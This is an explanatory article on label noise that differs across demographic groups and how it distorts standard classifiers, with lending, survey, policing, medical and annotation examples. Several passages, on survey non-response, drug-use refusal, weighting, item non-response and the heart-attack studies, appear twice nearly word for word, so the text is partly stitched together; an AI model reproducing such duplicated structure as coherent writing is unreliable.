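# Unequal label-noise rates across demographic groups and their effect on standard classifiers

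## True labels, recorded labels and kinds of label noise

Binary classification is the machine-learning task of sorting cases into two categories, such as patients with a disease and patients without it, or people who earn more than some threshold and people who earn less. A program learns to do this from past cases that already have an answer, called the label. Some labels are wrong because clerks mistype, doctors miss diagnoses, or people misreport their incomes. Computer scientists call these errors label noise, and Dana Angluin and Philip Laird presented the basic model of it in a 1988 paper.

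Label errors are often more common in some demographic groups than in others, and standard learning methods do not account for this. In *Classification Under Misspecification*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) found on a widely used income dataset that predictions for one group can get much worse when the labels of people outside that group become noisier.

### A classifier and its errors

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each past borrower, it has features such as income, years in the current job and number of existing debts. It also has a recorded label, either "repaid" (positive) or "defaulted" (negative). The true label is whether the borrower actually repaid, which the bank may not know. For example, if a clerk credits the last payments to the wrong account, the bank records a repaid loan as a default.

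Most classifiers compute a score from the features and compare it with a cut-off. Suppose a bank gives applicants 2 points for every 10,000 of income and 1 point for every year in the job, subtracts 3 points for every debt, and lends to those who score above 10. An applicant with an income of 40,000, six years in the job and one debt scores 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 and gets the loan. With a second debt, the score would be 8 and the bank would refuse. A rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off is called a halfspace because, if each applicant is plotted as a point with one axis per feature, the cut-off divides the space in two. The boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more.

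Logistic regression is the most common way of learning the weights from data. It converts the weighted sum z into a probability using the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−z). A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, with no allowance for the possibility that some of those labels are wrong. The search minimises the logistic loss, a smooth penalty that grows as the model gives a recorded label a lower probability. This loss is called a convex surrogate loss because it is a convex function used in place of the count of mistakes, which is far harder to minimise. With the cut-off at 0.5, logistic regression makes its decisions by a halfspace.

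Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 600 of them would repay it, so the base rate is 60%. The classifier accepts 480 of those 600, which gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%. It also accepts 100 of the 400 who would default, a false positive rate of 25%. These totals can hide differences between groups. The 600 good applicants might include 500 from group A, of whom the classifier accepts 430, and 100 from group B, of whom it accepts 50. The true positive rate is then 86% for group A and 50% for group B. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) measure discrimination by such gaps between groups, in false positive rates, false negative rates or overall error.

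Each rate can also be calculated from the recorded labels instead of the true ones. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use separate symbols for the two versions, which can differ. Suppose the classifier accepts 50 of the 100 good applicants in group B, and 20 of the 50 it refuses are wrongly recorded as defaulters. The bank then sees 80 good applicants in that group, 50 of them accepted, and reports a true positive rate of 62.5% instead of the real 50%.

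### Kinds of label noise

In the simplest model, called random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same fixed probability below one half, regardless of who the person is (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). At a noise rate of 10%, about 100 of the bank's 1,000 records are wrong. This noise is fairly benign because a better rule still disagrees with fewer records on average. If a rule has true error R and the noise rate is η, it disagrees with the recorded labels at an expected rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. With 20% noise, a rule that is wrong about 5% of people disagrees with 23% of the records, and a rule that is wrong about 15% disagrees with 29%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. Learning takes more data as a result, and the sample size in Angluin and Laird's guarantee grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², a factor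 of about 2.8 at 20% noise and 100 at 45%. That guarantee covers a learner that minimises the number of disagreements, which logistic regression does not do.

The rate may also depend on the true label. Here a is the probability that a true positive is recorded as a negative, and b is the probability that a true negative is recorded as a positive. If a is 5% and b is 1%, about 30 of the bank's 600 repayers and about 4 of its 400 defaulters are recorded wrongly. Theorists usually require a + b to be below 1, so either rate alone may exceed one half. When b is zero, the noise is one-sided, because the only errors are true positives recorded as negatives. This is called under-recording below. A disease register is an example, since undiagnosed patients count as healthy while few healthy people count as ill. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes a field of research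 that treats its data in this way.

In group-dependent noise, the probability that a label is flipped also depends on the person's group. Wang and colleagues define it by a separate pair of flip rates for each group, with no further dependence on the features. Their example is a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. For two groups of borrowers, the probabilities might be as follows.

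Group A:

| | File says "repaid" | File says "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| Really repaid | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Really defaulted | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Group B:

| | File says "repaid" | File says "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| Really repaid | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Really defaulted | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The file mislabels 5 of every 100 borrowers who repaid in group A and 30 of every 100 in group B. A group's overall noise rate also depends on its base rate. If 60% of group B repay, 20% of the group's records are wrong; if only 20% repay, 10% are. The same format can describe other patterns. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) simulates a selection process that favours one group and harms the other, as when a firm prefers male applicants. It overwrites labels with a positive in the favoured group and with a negative in the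 other, at the same rate, so only b is above zero in the favoured group and only a is above zero in the other.

Bounded noise, also called Massart noise after the mathematician Pascal Massart, lets the error rate differ from person to person in any way, provided it never exceeds a ceiling below one half. With a ceiling of 0.4, a recorded label might be wrong with probability 0.01 for a salaried employee, 0.25 for a freelancer and 0.4 for somebody whose income comes in cash. Diochnos motivates the model by noting that experts find some cases harder to label than others. Chen, Koehler and colleagues offer a second reading, in which an adversary controls a random share of the records and may falsify them or leave them alone. Their example is a labelling job that an agency distributes among many workers, a few of them prejudiced. No person's error rate is higher under bounded noise than under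 uniform noise at the ceiling rate, yet algorithms that cope with uniform noise can fail under bounded noise, and learning a halfspace under it has proved hard.

Bounded and group-dependent noise overlap, but neither contains the other. A group whose positives flip with probability 0.7 is outside the bounded model. The bounded model also assumes that the features fully determine the true label, which no bank's features do. If the features did determine it and every flip rate in the tables were below one half, group-dependent noise would be a special case of bounded noise.

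The most extreme kind of label noise is arbitrary corruption, in which an adversary chooses which labels to change. If the adversary can change 10% of the labels in the bank's 1,000 records and group B contains exactly 100 good borrowers, it can relabel all 100, leaving no recorded good borrowers in group B. Bounded noise with a ceiling of 10% would change at most about 10 of those 100 labels on average. Learning a halfspace under arbitrary label changes is computationally hard, even if the rule only has to be slightly better than guessing. Some models also let the adversary replace a person's features. In one of these, malicious noise, records are selected at random and the adversary can rewrite them at will. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved, and Diochnos later reproved, that under malicious noise no method can guarantee a true error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing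 an error below 5% therefore requires a noise rate below about 4.8%.

Papers name these categories differently. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* calls noise "at random" when it depends only on the true label and "not at random" when it also depends on the features. Diochnos also calls feature-dependent noise "at random" if it arises by chance, and reserves "not at random" for noise introduced by an adversary. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat group-dependent noise as feature-dependent because group membership is one of the features. The same noise can therefore be "at random" in one paper and "not at random" in another, so it is safer to look at what the flip rate depends on.

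### The chance of a positive record

All the models in which chance does the flipping lead to one short formula. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, state it in a general form, with flip rates that may vary from person to person. Let p be the chance that somebody with given features has a positive true label. A positive record can come about in two ways. The true label is positive and survives, with probability (1 − a)p, or it is negative and flips, with probability b(1 − p). The sum is

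q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p.

As p goes from 0 to 1, q changes linearly from b to 1 − a, so noise narrows the range of probabilities. If a + b = 1, q is the same for every p, and the records contain no information about p. Otherwise, anyone who knows a and b can recover p from q using p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

Two applicants, one from each group in the tables, both have a 65% chance of repaying. The chance of a positive record is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.635 in group A and 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.65, about 0.47, in group B. A learner that estimated both of these chances perfectly and accepted everyone above one half would accept the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B. An applicant from group B would need a true repayment chance of about 69% to be accepted.

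Things are different when flips are equally likely in both directions. Put a = b = f and subtract one half from both sides, and the formula becomes

q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

Since f is below one half, the factor 1 − 2f is positive, so noise moves each probability towards one half but leaves q on the same side of it as p. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds even when f differs from person to person, including when one group has much more two-way noise than another. Unequal noise rates alone therefore do not change the ideal decision at a cut-off of one half.

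This result depends on the cut-off being one half, but lenders usually require better than even odds of repayment. Suppose a bank lends only above an 80% chance of repayment, and two-way noise is 20%. An applicant whose true probability of repayment is p then has a recorded probability of 0.2 + 0.6p. This never exceeds 0.8, so a bank that keeps its cut-off at 0.8 lends to nobody. The correct cut-off on the recorded scale is 0.68. In general it is t + f(1 − 2t) for a true cut-off t and noise rate f, so the bank has to know f. The result also describes the best possible rule, given unlimited data and no restriction on the rule's shape. Logistic regression has to use one set of weights and a straight boundary for everybody, and the guarantee can fail for a learner restricted in this way.

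### Four problems that resemble label noise

Some outcomes are hard to predict even from perfect records. For example, a borrower with an excellent history may lose a job and default, in which case the label "defaulted" is correct. Eliminating recording errors would remove all label noise but none of this uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse because they can have the same mathematical form. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, point out that their model of true labels is formally the same as random classification noise, since the labels depart from the best available rule at a constant rate. In their model, however, these departures are the rule's errors rather than mistakes in the labels, a difference that cannot be detected from the dataset alone.

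Chen, Johansson and Sontag use "noise" to mean unpredictability, and they explicitly exclude biased labels from their analysis. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that unequal unpredictability across groups is often called "label bias", which is confusing. Unequal unpredictability is a serious problem in its own right. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used US credit score predicts default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, by a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The main reason was the content of their credit files, which might, for instance, show few loans or few years of history. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. Cleaner labels would not supply the missing history either, so this problem calls for better features.

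A group may also have too few examples, so that the fitted rule varies a lot from one sample to the next and makes large errors in that group by chance. More data from the same source fixes this, whereas more data with the same label noise only gives a more precise estimate of the same distorted rule. The reason for the shortage also matters. Blum and Stangl distinguish wrong labels from under-representation bias, in which positive examples from the disadvantaged group are missing from the data but every remaining label is correct. Suppose the best rule would accept 900 people from that group, of whom 600 are truly positive and 300 truly negative. If only a third of the positives stay in the data, negatives outnumber them by 300 to 200, and a learner that follows the majority rejects all such people. Flipping the labels of slightly more than a quarter of the 600 positives would have the same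 result. Selective loss can therefore have the same effect as label noise, and a larger sample with the same gaps does not correct it.

Features can be wrong as well as labels. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this produces group differences even when the labels are correct, the data are unlimited and everybody's features have the same amount of random error. In its main example, an admissions office sees a student's knowledge only through exam scores. Because the scores are unreliable, the best-fitting line gives them less weight and pulls each prediction towards the overall average. In a numerical example with two groups whose true averages are 1 and 4, the fitted line has a slope of 8/11 instead of the true slope of 1. The lower group's average prediction is therefore too high, at about 1.27, and the higher group's is too low, at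 about 3.45. Random error in the outcome would not have caused this, since errors in a numerical target that average to zero leave the fitted line unchanged. Errors in yes-or-no labels can't average to zero in the same way, because a label that should be positive can only be wrong by being negative.

Lastly, a label may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is an American health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Hospitals wanted to find patients with great medical need, but the algorithm predicted medical spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that, because of unequal access to care, Black patients incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients and so were less likely to get a place in the programme. The cost figures could still be correct, in which case an audit that checked them against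 invoices would find no errors. For this reason, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* lists proxy failure separately from failures in producing labels. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a system can also pass group-fairness tests while predicting the wrong quantity.

This problem overlaps with label noise. If somebody measures need directly in a sample of patients, "high cost" becomes an error-prone record of "high need", and we can write a flip table for each group, as for the borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that someone could measure but has not, such as detailed health needs, from targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour. For unobservable targets, the table entries have to be assumed.

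John Goyder's book *The Silent Minority* deals with who takes part in surveys, as do Ofstedal and Weir on recruiting and retaining minority participants in an American study of health and retirement, and Laganà and colleagues on how well social surveys represent national minorities. Differences in who takes part are a separate problem from differences in who answers wrongly, although a survey can easily have both.

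If 100 people in a group of 200 use drugs and 40 of the users refuse to be interviewed, the data contain 60 users and 100 non-users, all correctly labelled. If the same 40 take part and deny using drugs, the data contain 60 recorded users and 140 recorded non-users, 40 of whom are wrongly labelled. Refusal leaves the 40 out of the training data, but denial adds their ages, jobs and addresses with the label "no", which trains the classifier to predict that people like them do not use drugs.

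Surveys usually correct for non-response by giving more weight to participants from under-represented groups. This works if the people who refused resemble participants of the same age, sex and other demographic characteristics. It does not correct false answers, and if the under-represented group also misreports more, the extra weight gives its errors more influence. Weighting by demographic group also fails when people refuse because they use drugs. The group's recorded base rate is then too low even if every remaining label is right, which is the under-representation bias that Blum and Stangl describe.

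Refusing to answer a single question, known as item non-response, produces a missing label that can later become a wrong one. The review of drug surveys cites research in which African Americans and separated or divorced people were less likely to answer questions about illicit drugs, while women and people over 55 were more likely to. Another study in the same review found no difference for minority groups. If an analyst codes every blank as "no", each drug user who skipped the question gets a wrong label, and the groups that skip more get a higher noise rate. It is therefore worth checking how a dataset treats blanks before attributing its errors to the respondents.

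*Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* (Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues, 2024) tested whether surgeons would recognise a heart attack after an operation. An online survey randomly showed each respondent a case with either a male or a female patient. In 205 completed surveys, respondents recognised the heart attack at the first question in 55.6% of the male cases and 32.0% of the female cases.

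If doctors recorded their first impression as the diagnosis, the flip rate for true heart attacks would be about 44% for men and 68% for women. But doctors usually order tests first, and respondents started cardiac tests in 94% of male cases and 76% of female cases. If those tests caught every heart attack, the final record would be wrong for 6% of the men and 24% of the women. Both rates would be much lower, but the women's rate would be four times the men's instead of about one and a half times. These figures come from responses to a patient on a screen, and a surgeon treating a real patient could also see the patient get worse and reconsider.

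Unequal testing also occurs among real patients. *Implementation and impact analysis of a transitional care pathway* describes a hospital programme for people who came to the emergency department with heart complaints. In its first 120 days, 44.3% of the men and 28.6% of the women had further cardiac tests. Within 30 days, 6.8% of the men and 16.9% of the women came back. Staff said that male patients insisted more on being tested, even when the guidelines did not call for it. Part of the gap may therefore be unnecessary tests for men, and a return visit does not prove that doctors missed anything. Still, the programme shows how a difference in the records can begin with what patients ask for, even when no doctor misjudges a symptom.

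## Why recorded labels are wrong more often for some groups

To find out how often a label is wrong, researchers need a second, more accurate measurement of the same people. They can check borrowers' reports against a lender's records, questionnaire answers against a urine test, or a doctor's first diagnosis against a panel's. Comparing the two measurements within each group gives that group's flip rates: a, the share of actual positives labeled negative, and b, the share of actual negatives labeled positive. Few studies do all of this. Many report only that two groups' records differ, which would happen even if every label were correct, provided the groups themselves differed.

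### Trust in lenders

Chen and colleagues suggest that members of some groups might distrust microcredit lenders, which make small loans to poor people, and so report less accurately about themselves. This is one way noise rates could come to differ. In support, they cite Timothy Guinnane on Irish credit cooperatives, Francesco Galassi on Italian rural banks, and a review of research on saving by the poor. This literature discusses trust mostly to explain why people join a bank, deposit money or repay loans, and contains little on whether they answer questions truthfully.

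From 1894 a reform society set up credit cooperatives in rural Ireland on the German model, in which villagers pooled deposits and lent to neighbours whose habits they knew. The Irish cooperatives found borrowers easily but attracted hardly any depositors, and the scheme failed. Guinnane (2005), in *Trust*, gives three reasons. Savers already had the Post Office Savings Bank, which was safe and close at hand. The movement had no outside auditors like Germany's, and some cooperatives barely kept books. Committees were also reluctant to make neighbours repay, since the money at risk came from a government department and not from other villagers. Guinnane says that none of these reasons involves trust as other scholars use the word. *Raiffeisenism abroad*, which compares Ireland with the Netherlands, also attributes the Irish failure to established competitors.

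In *Measuring Social Capital*, Galassi instead reads Guinnane's original study as an account of low social capital, and asks whether mistrust between neighbours kept southern Italian farmers out of similar banks. Members had unlimited liability, so a few defaults could ruin everybody. In 1910 there were 24.3 such banks per 100,000 farm workers in the north and 6.8 in the centre and south. Galassi models the decision to join and finds that farmers in the two regions faced different choices, but it is unclear whether the difference was large enough to explain the whole gap without culture.

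Modern studies of saving have the same limit, because a person who stays away from a bank leaves no record there, right or wrong. In western Kenya, Dupas and colleagues (2012) offered free savings accounts to people who had none. About 62% took one up and 18% actively used it. In follow-up interviews, some of those who stayed away called the bank unreliable or feared embezzlement. By contrast, in a Mexican survey reported by Djankov and colleagues (2008), only 2% of households without an account gave lack of confidence as their reason, while 89% said they did not have enough money. The nearest thing to evidence about disclosure is in History Ireland's *Irish Credit Unions*, which describes people's reluctance to reveal their personal affairs to a committee of neighbours, possibly including the parish priest. This reluctance discouraged people from using the banks, but there is no sign that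 those who did apply lied.

The microcredit example also fits poorly because distrust would mostly make the features less accurate. Applicants report their own income and debts, which the lender uses as features, but the lender records whether they repaid. Distrust would make the labels less accurate only where a classifier predicts something people report about themselves, such as income in a census.

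### Self-reports checked against records

*Lying About Borrowing* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007), which Chen and colleagues do not cite, offers much more direct evidence. It compares what people in South Africa told an interviewer with a lender's records. The loans ran for four months at an annual rate of roughly 200%. An independent survey firm interviewed 553 first-time applicants 6 to 12 months later. Of the 156 who had received a loan, nearly half reported no recent borrowing from any financial institution. Reporting a loan that did not exist was far rarer, so most errors were unreported loans.

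Women were 13 percentage points more likely than men to hide the loan, but the rate also depended on who asked and whether the borrower lived with a partner.

| Borrowers | Share who did not report the loan |
|---|---|
| Women interviewed by men | 62% |
| Women interviewed by women | 42% |
| Men, whoever interviewed them | 40% |
| Women living with a partner | 43% |
| Women not living with a partner | 62% |
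| Men living with a partner | 52% |
| Men not living with a partner | 32% |

Women interviewed by women were about as truthful as men. The difference between the groups therefore comes partly from the interview, and a survey firm could shrink it by changing who conducts the interviews. Income, race and creditworthiness had little statistically significant correlation with hiding a loan, so misreporting in this sample did not clearly follow the usual lines of social disadvantage. But with only 156 borrowers to divide into subgroups, some real differences could have gone undetected. The borrowers were also marginal applicants for very expensive loans, so the rates may not apply to ordinary bank customers.

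Karlan and Zinman list several possible motives: the stigma of borrowing, a wish to hide the loan from a spouse, and fear that the information would reach debt collectors or fraudsters. The fear of debt collectors is close to Chen and colleagues' explanation. The study did not test these motives against each other, and its figures fit the spouse explanation for men but contradict it for women.

Researchers sometimes have no records to check self-reports against. Karlan and Zinman (2012), in *List Randomization for Sensitive Behavior*, studied how borrowers in Peru and the Philippines had spent their loans, using a technique that lets people hide their answers. In its usual form, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the average count is 2.1 in the first half and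 2.5 in the second, the sensitive statement is true of about 40% of people. Direct questions understated how often borrowers spent the money on something other than their business. Researchers can use this method to show that a group's self-reports are wrong, but not to correct anyone's label, because they can't tell which individuals gave a false answer.

Researchers can check self-reported drug use with chemical tests. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test*, a pilot study in north-western Iran, found that self-reports had low sensitivity and high specificity. Users often denied taking drugs, while non-users mostly told the truth, so the errors ran mainly in one direction, as they did with the South African loans.

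The same paper contrasts this result with a sensitivity of 93% in earlier research, where only 7% of users denied their use. It suggests that stigma may explain part of the gap. The people in the pilot study were Azari and live where drug use is not socially accepted, whereas Turkmen in northern Iran use opium as a traditional medicine and attach no stigma to it. Differences in method between the studies could also explain some of the gap.

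Stigma also makes the same people answer some questions less accurately than others. *Comparison of Self-Reported Substance Use with Outcomes of Urine Testing* covers 734 urine samples from 382 African men who have sex with men. Of the participants whose samples showed alcohol, 76.7% reported drinking, but participants reported drug use in only 9.0% of the cases where a sample showed drugs. Poor memory is unlikely to explain the low figure for drugs, because the urine tests detected use from the past week at most, while the question about drugs covered at least the past six months. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether these men concealed more than others would have.

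People misreport respectable behaviour in the opposite direction. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review of this research, notes that people over-report voting and exercise. A dataset that takes "voted in the last election" from a questionnaire therefore has false positives, while a dataset on drug use has false negatives. A correction designed for one would make the other less accurate.

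### Missing people and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues also cite three works on who takes part in surveys: John Goyder's book *The Silent Minority*, Ofstedal and Weir on recruiting and retaining minority participants in an American study of health and retirement, and Laganà and colleagues on how well social surveys represent national minorities. Unequal participation is a different problem from some groups answering wrongly more often, although a survey can easily have both.

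If 40 of the 100 drug users in a group of 200 people refuse an interview, the data contain 60 users and 100 non-users, all correctly labelled. If those 40 take part and deny using drugs, the data contain 60 recorded users and 140 recorded non-users, and 40 of the non-user labels are wrong. A classifier trained on these data is given the 40 users' ages, jobs and addresses with the answer "no", and learns to predict that people like them do not use drugs.

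The usual correction for non-response is to give more weight to respondents from under-represented groups. This works if the people who refused resemble respondents of the same age, sex and so on. It doesn't correct false answers, and if the under-represented group also misreports more, the extra weight gives its errors more influence. Weighting by demographic group also fails when people refuse because they use drugs. The group's recorded base rate is then too low even if every remaining label is right, which is the under-representation bias that Blum and Stangl describe.

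Item non-response, where a respondent refuses a single question, leaves a label missing. If an analyst codes every blank as "no", each drug user who skipped the question gets a wrong label, and the groups that skip more get a higher noise rate. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites research in which African Americans and separated or divorced people were less likely to answer questions about illicit drugs, while women and people aged 55 and over were more likely to. Another study in the same review found no such differences. It is therefore worth checking how a dataset treats blanks before attributing its wrong labels to false answers.

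### Crimes that victims do not report

Police data record a crime only if somebody reports or discovers it and an officer then registers and classifies it. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) points out that these steps can vary from place to place with trust in institutions, the intensity of policing and administrative practice. The resulting errors are far more often unreported crimes than recorded crimes that never happened.

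Suppose district A has 60 robberies a year and its residents report 70% of them, while district B has 100 and its residents report 30%. The police record 42 in district A and 30 in district B. A program that sends patrols to the district with the most recorded crime will send them to A, the safer district. Underreporting only leaves crimes out of the records, but it causes errors in both directions when districts are labelled from those records, because A is wrongly labelled "most dangerous" and B wrongly is not.

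Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this mechanism in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often residents of each district fell victim to crime and how often they reported it. Because the crimes were simulated, the researchers could compare the true pattern with what a standard prediction model learned from the reported crimes alone. The predicted hot spots shifted from places with high crime and low reporting towards places where victims reported more, which can lead to too little policing in some areas and too much in others. The simulation shows how unequal reporting affects such a model, but the evidence that reporting rates differ comes from the survey, which is also self-reported and has the weaknesses already described.

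Crimes that police discover themselves can have the opposite bias. Officers find drug possession mainly where they patrol, so a heavily policed neighbourhood may have the most complete records for drugs and, if residents distrust the police, the least complete ones for burglary. Which group has more label noise can therefore depend on the type of crime, even within one city's police data. Arrest records have a related problem when developers use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) links differential enforcement to risk scores based on re-arrest.

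Comparing regions within the police data can show an auditor where to look for under-reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* uses a version of this approach, matching each region with others that resemble it and checking whether its reporting profile is out of line with theirs. The paper states explicitly that this does not estimate missing crime, since a region may differ from its peers for other reasons. And if all the peers under-report in the same way, the comparison will not detect it.

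### Missed diagnoses

Heart disease in women is the standard medical example. Comparing the records of male and female patients cannot show whether doctors diagnose the same symptoms differently, because the sexes differ in how often they have the disease and in their symptoms. Researchers therefore use invented patients, or vignettes. *Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease* describes a careful version in which professional actors play a patient from a fixed script. The symptoms include chest pressure that worsens with exertion and eases with rest, and the actor holds a clenched fist to the breastbone. The researchers vary the patient's age, sex, race and social status but not the symptoms, so any systematic difference in diagnosis must come from how doctors respond to those characteristics.

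Nancy Maserejian and colleagues (2009) showed such videos to 128 doctors. The doctors were less certain of a heart-disease diagnosis for middle-aged women than for men of the same age. They were also about twice as likely to name a mental health condition as their most certain diagnosis for the women.

In a newer experiment, *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024) used an online case to test whether surgeons would recognise a heart attack in a patient after an operation. The survey randomly showed each respondent either a male or a female patient. In 205 completed surveys, respondents recognised the heart attack at the first question in 55.6% of the male cases and 32.0% of the female ones.

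If doctors recorded their first impression as the diagnosis, the flip rate for true heart attacks would be about 44% for men and 68% for women. Usually, though, they order tests first. Respondents started cardiac tests in 94% of male cases and 76% of female cases. If those tests caught every heart attack, the final record would be wrong for 6% of the men and 24% of the women. Testing would therefore make both rates much lower, but the women's rate would go from about one and a half times the men's to four times. The respondents were judging a patient on a screen, whereas a surgeon treating a real patient could also see the patient get worse and reconsider.

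Unequal testing appears with real patients too. *Implementation and impact analysis of a transitional care pathway* describes a hospital programme for people who had come to the emergency department with heart complaints. In its first 120 days, 44.3% of the men and 28.6% of the women had further cardiac tests, while 6.8% of the men and 16.9% of the women came back within 30 days. Staff said that male patients insisted more on tests, even when the guidelines did not call for them. Part of the testing gap may therefore come from unnecessary tests for men, and a return visit does not prove that doctors missed anything. Still, the findings suggest that a difference in the records can begin with what patients ask for, even when no doctor misjudges a symptom.

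To measure error rates directly, researchers have to follow real patients until the cause of their symptoms is clear. In *Gender bias revisited*, Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues (2011) followed 1,212 consecutive patients with chest pain in German general practice for six months. An independent panel then reviewed each case and decided what had caused the pain, which gave every patient a reference label. However, the panel depends on the clinical data, so if doctors test women less, it has less evidence for women and may repeat some of the original mistakes.

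The experiments suggest that heart disease is under-recorded, more so among women. The cause is less certain. *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*, a review of research on a severe type of heart attack, says that women's physical complaints have often been attributed to psychological causes. It adds that gender bias is hard to measure and may not be the only reason for the disparities. Women more often report anxiety and related complaints such as breathlessness and nausea, which makes diagnosis harder. The vignettes describe the same symptoms for men and women, so they probably leave out part of the error that occurs in practice.

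### Annotators

Many datasets have no existing records to take labels from, so their makers pay people to label the data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for offensive language. Classifiers trained on these labels marked tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In a separate experiment, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading the dialect. Here the positive label, "offensive", is the harmful one, and the errors are mainly false positives that affect speakers of the dialect more often.

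This evidence is weaker than a comparison with a ledger or a urine test, because there is no independent fact about whether a tweet is offensive, and the people it might offend disagree. The experiment shows only that annotators label tweets differently when they know more about the speaker. Calling the first label an error also requires judging that the better-informed label is right.

A common safeguard is to have several people label each item and take the majority label. Suppose five annotators err independently, and each mislabels 20% of items from one group and 30% from another. The majority label is then wrong about 6% of the time for the first group and 16% for the second. Voting lowers both error rates, but the second group's rate goes from one and a half times the first's to almost three times. If annotators misread a dialect more than half the time, voting increases the error rate,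 for example from 60% for each annotator to 68% for the majority.

The calculation also assumes that annotators err independently. Chen and colleagues imagine a labelling agency where only some workers are prejudiced, so the unprejudiced majority can outvote them. But adding more votes doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share. The concern is greater with language models, which developers now use as annotators. A single model may label the whole dataset, and if it misinterprets a phrase, it is likely to do so wherever the phrase occurs. Asking it again mostly produces the same answer. To find such errors, a developer has to get people who know the dialect to label a sample, then compare the model's error rates across groups.

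### Unequal costs of gaming a classifier

People who know how a classifier works may change their features to get a better result from it, and some can do this more easily than others. Chen and colleagues mention this as another possible source of unequal noise. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) give the example of university applicants who pay for test preparation that raises their scores without making them better prepared.

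In one model, an institution publishes its rule, and applicants then decide whether to raise their scores. They do so only if it changes the outcome and acceptance is worth what it takes. Suppose that everyone with a true mark of at least 60 out of 100 is qualified, and that adding up to 20 marks is worthwhile for members of group A, but only up to 10 for members of group B. A cut-off of 80 would be correct for group A, because only those with a true mark of 60 or more would reach it, but it would reject members of group B with true marks between 60 and 70. A cut-off of 70 would be correct for group B but would accept members of group A with true marks between 50 and 60. A cut-off of 75 would wrongly accept some members of group A and wrongly reject some members of group B.

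Every cut-off between 70 and 80 misclassifies people in a band of marks 10 points wide. If all marks are equally common and the groups are equally large, these cut-offs produce the same number of errors and differ only in how the errors are split between the groups. Hu and colleagues prove a general result for a wide range of costs. As long as manipulation never costs group B less than group A, and the standard for being qualified is no higher for B than for A, any sensible common rule makes only false-positive errors in group A and only false-negative errors in group B. This holds even if the institution knows all the costs, because it must apply one rule to both groups. Subsidising group B's preparation does not always help, and in some cases it benefits only the institution and leaves both groups worse off.

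In this model, applicants alter their features but their labels are correct, and the errors are in the institution's decisions. These errors become label noise if a later classifier is trained on the decisions and treats "admitted" as "qualified". Group A then has false positives and group B has false negatives, the same pattern that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues simulate.

If we instead treat the cut-off on displayed marks as the correct rule and the applicants' real qualifications as noisy labels, the noise is not bounded. With a cut-off of 75, members of group A whose true marks lie between 55 and 75 all raise them to 75, and so do members of group B between 65 and 75. Only members of group B still show marks between 60 and 65, and all of them are qualified. The rule is wrong about every one of them, so the noise rate in that range is 100%, while bounded noise requires a ceiling below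 50%. In any case, the result is a theorem about a model and does not establish how large the effect is at any real university or bank.

### How much of this is due to trust?

Experiments on privacy provide the best evidence that confidence in the listener affects people's answers. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes a large American drug survey that randomly assigned people to one of two questionnaires. In the first, people who admitted using a drug had to answer further questions about it, while those who said no skipped ahead, so an onlooker could guess who had said yes from the length of the interview. In the second, everyone answered all the questions. Reported use of all five illicit drugs tested was significantly lower with the first questionnaire. Reported alcohol use did not differ, so the researchers thought privacy was a more likely explanation than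 a wish to finish early. The same review reports that people generally admit to more drug use when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks.

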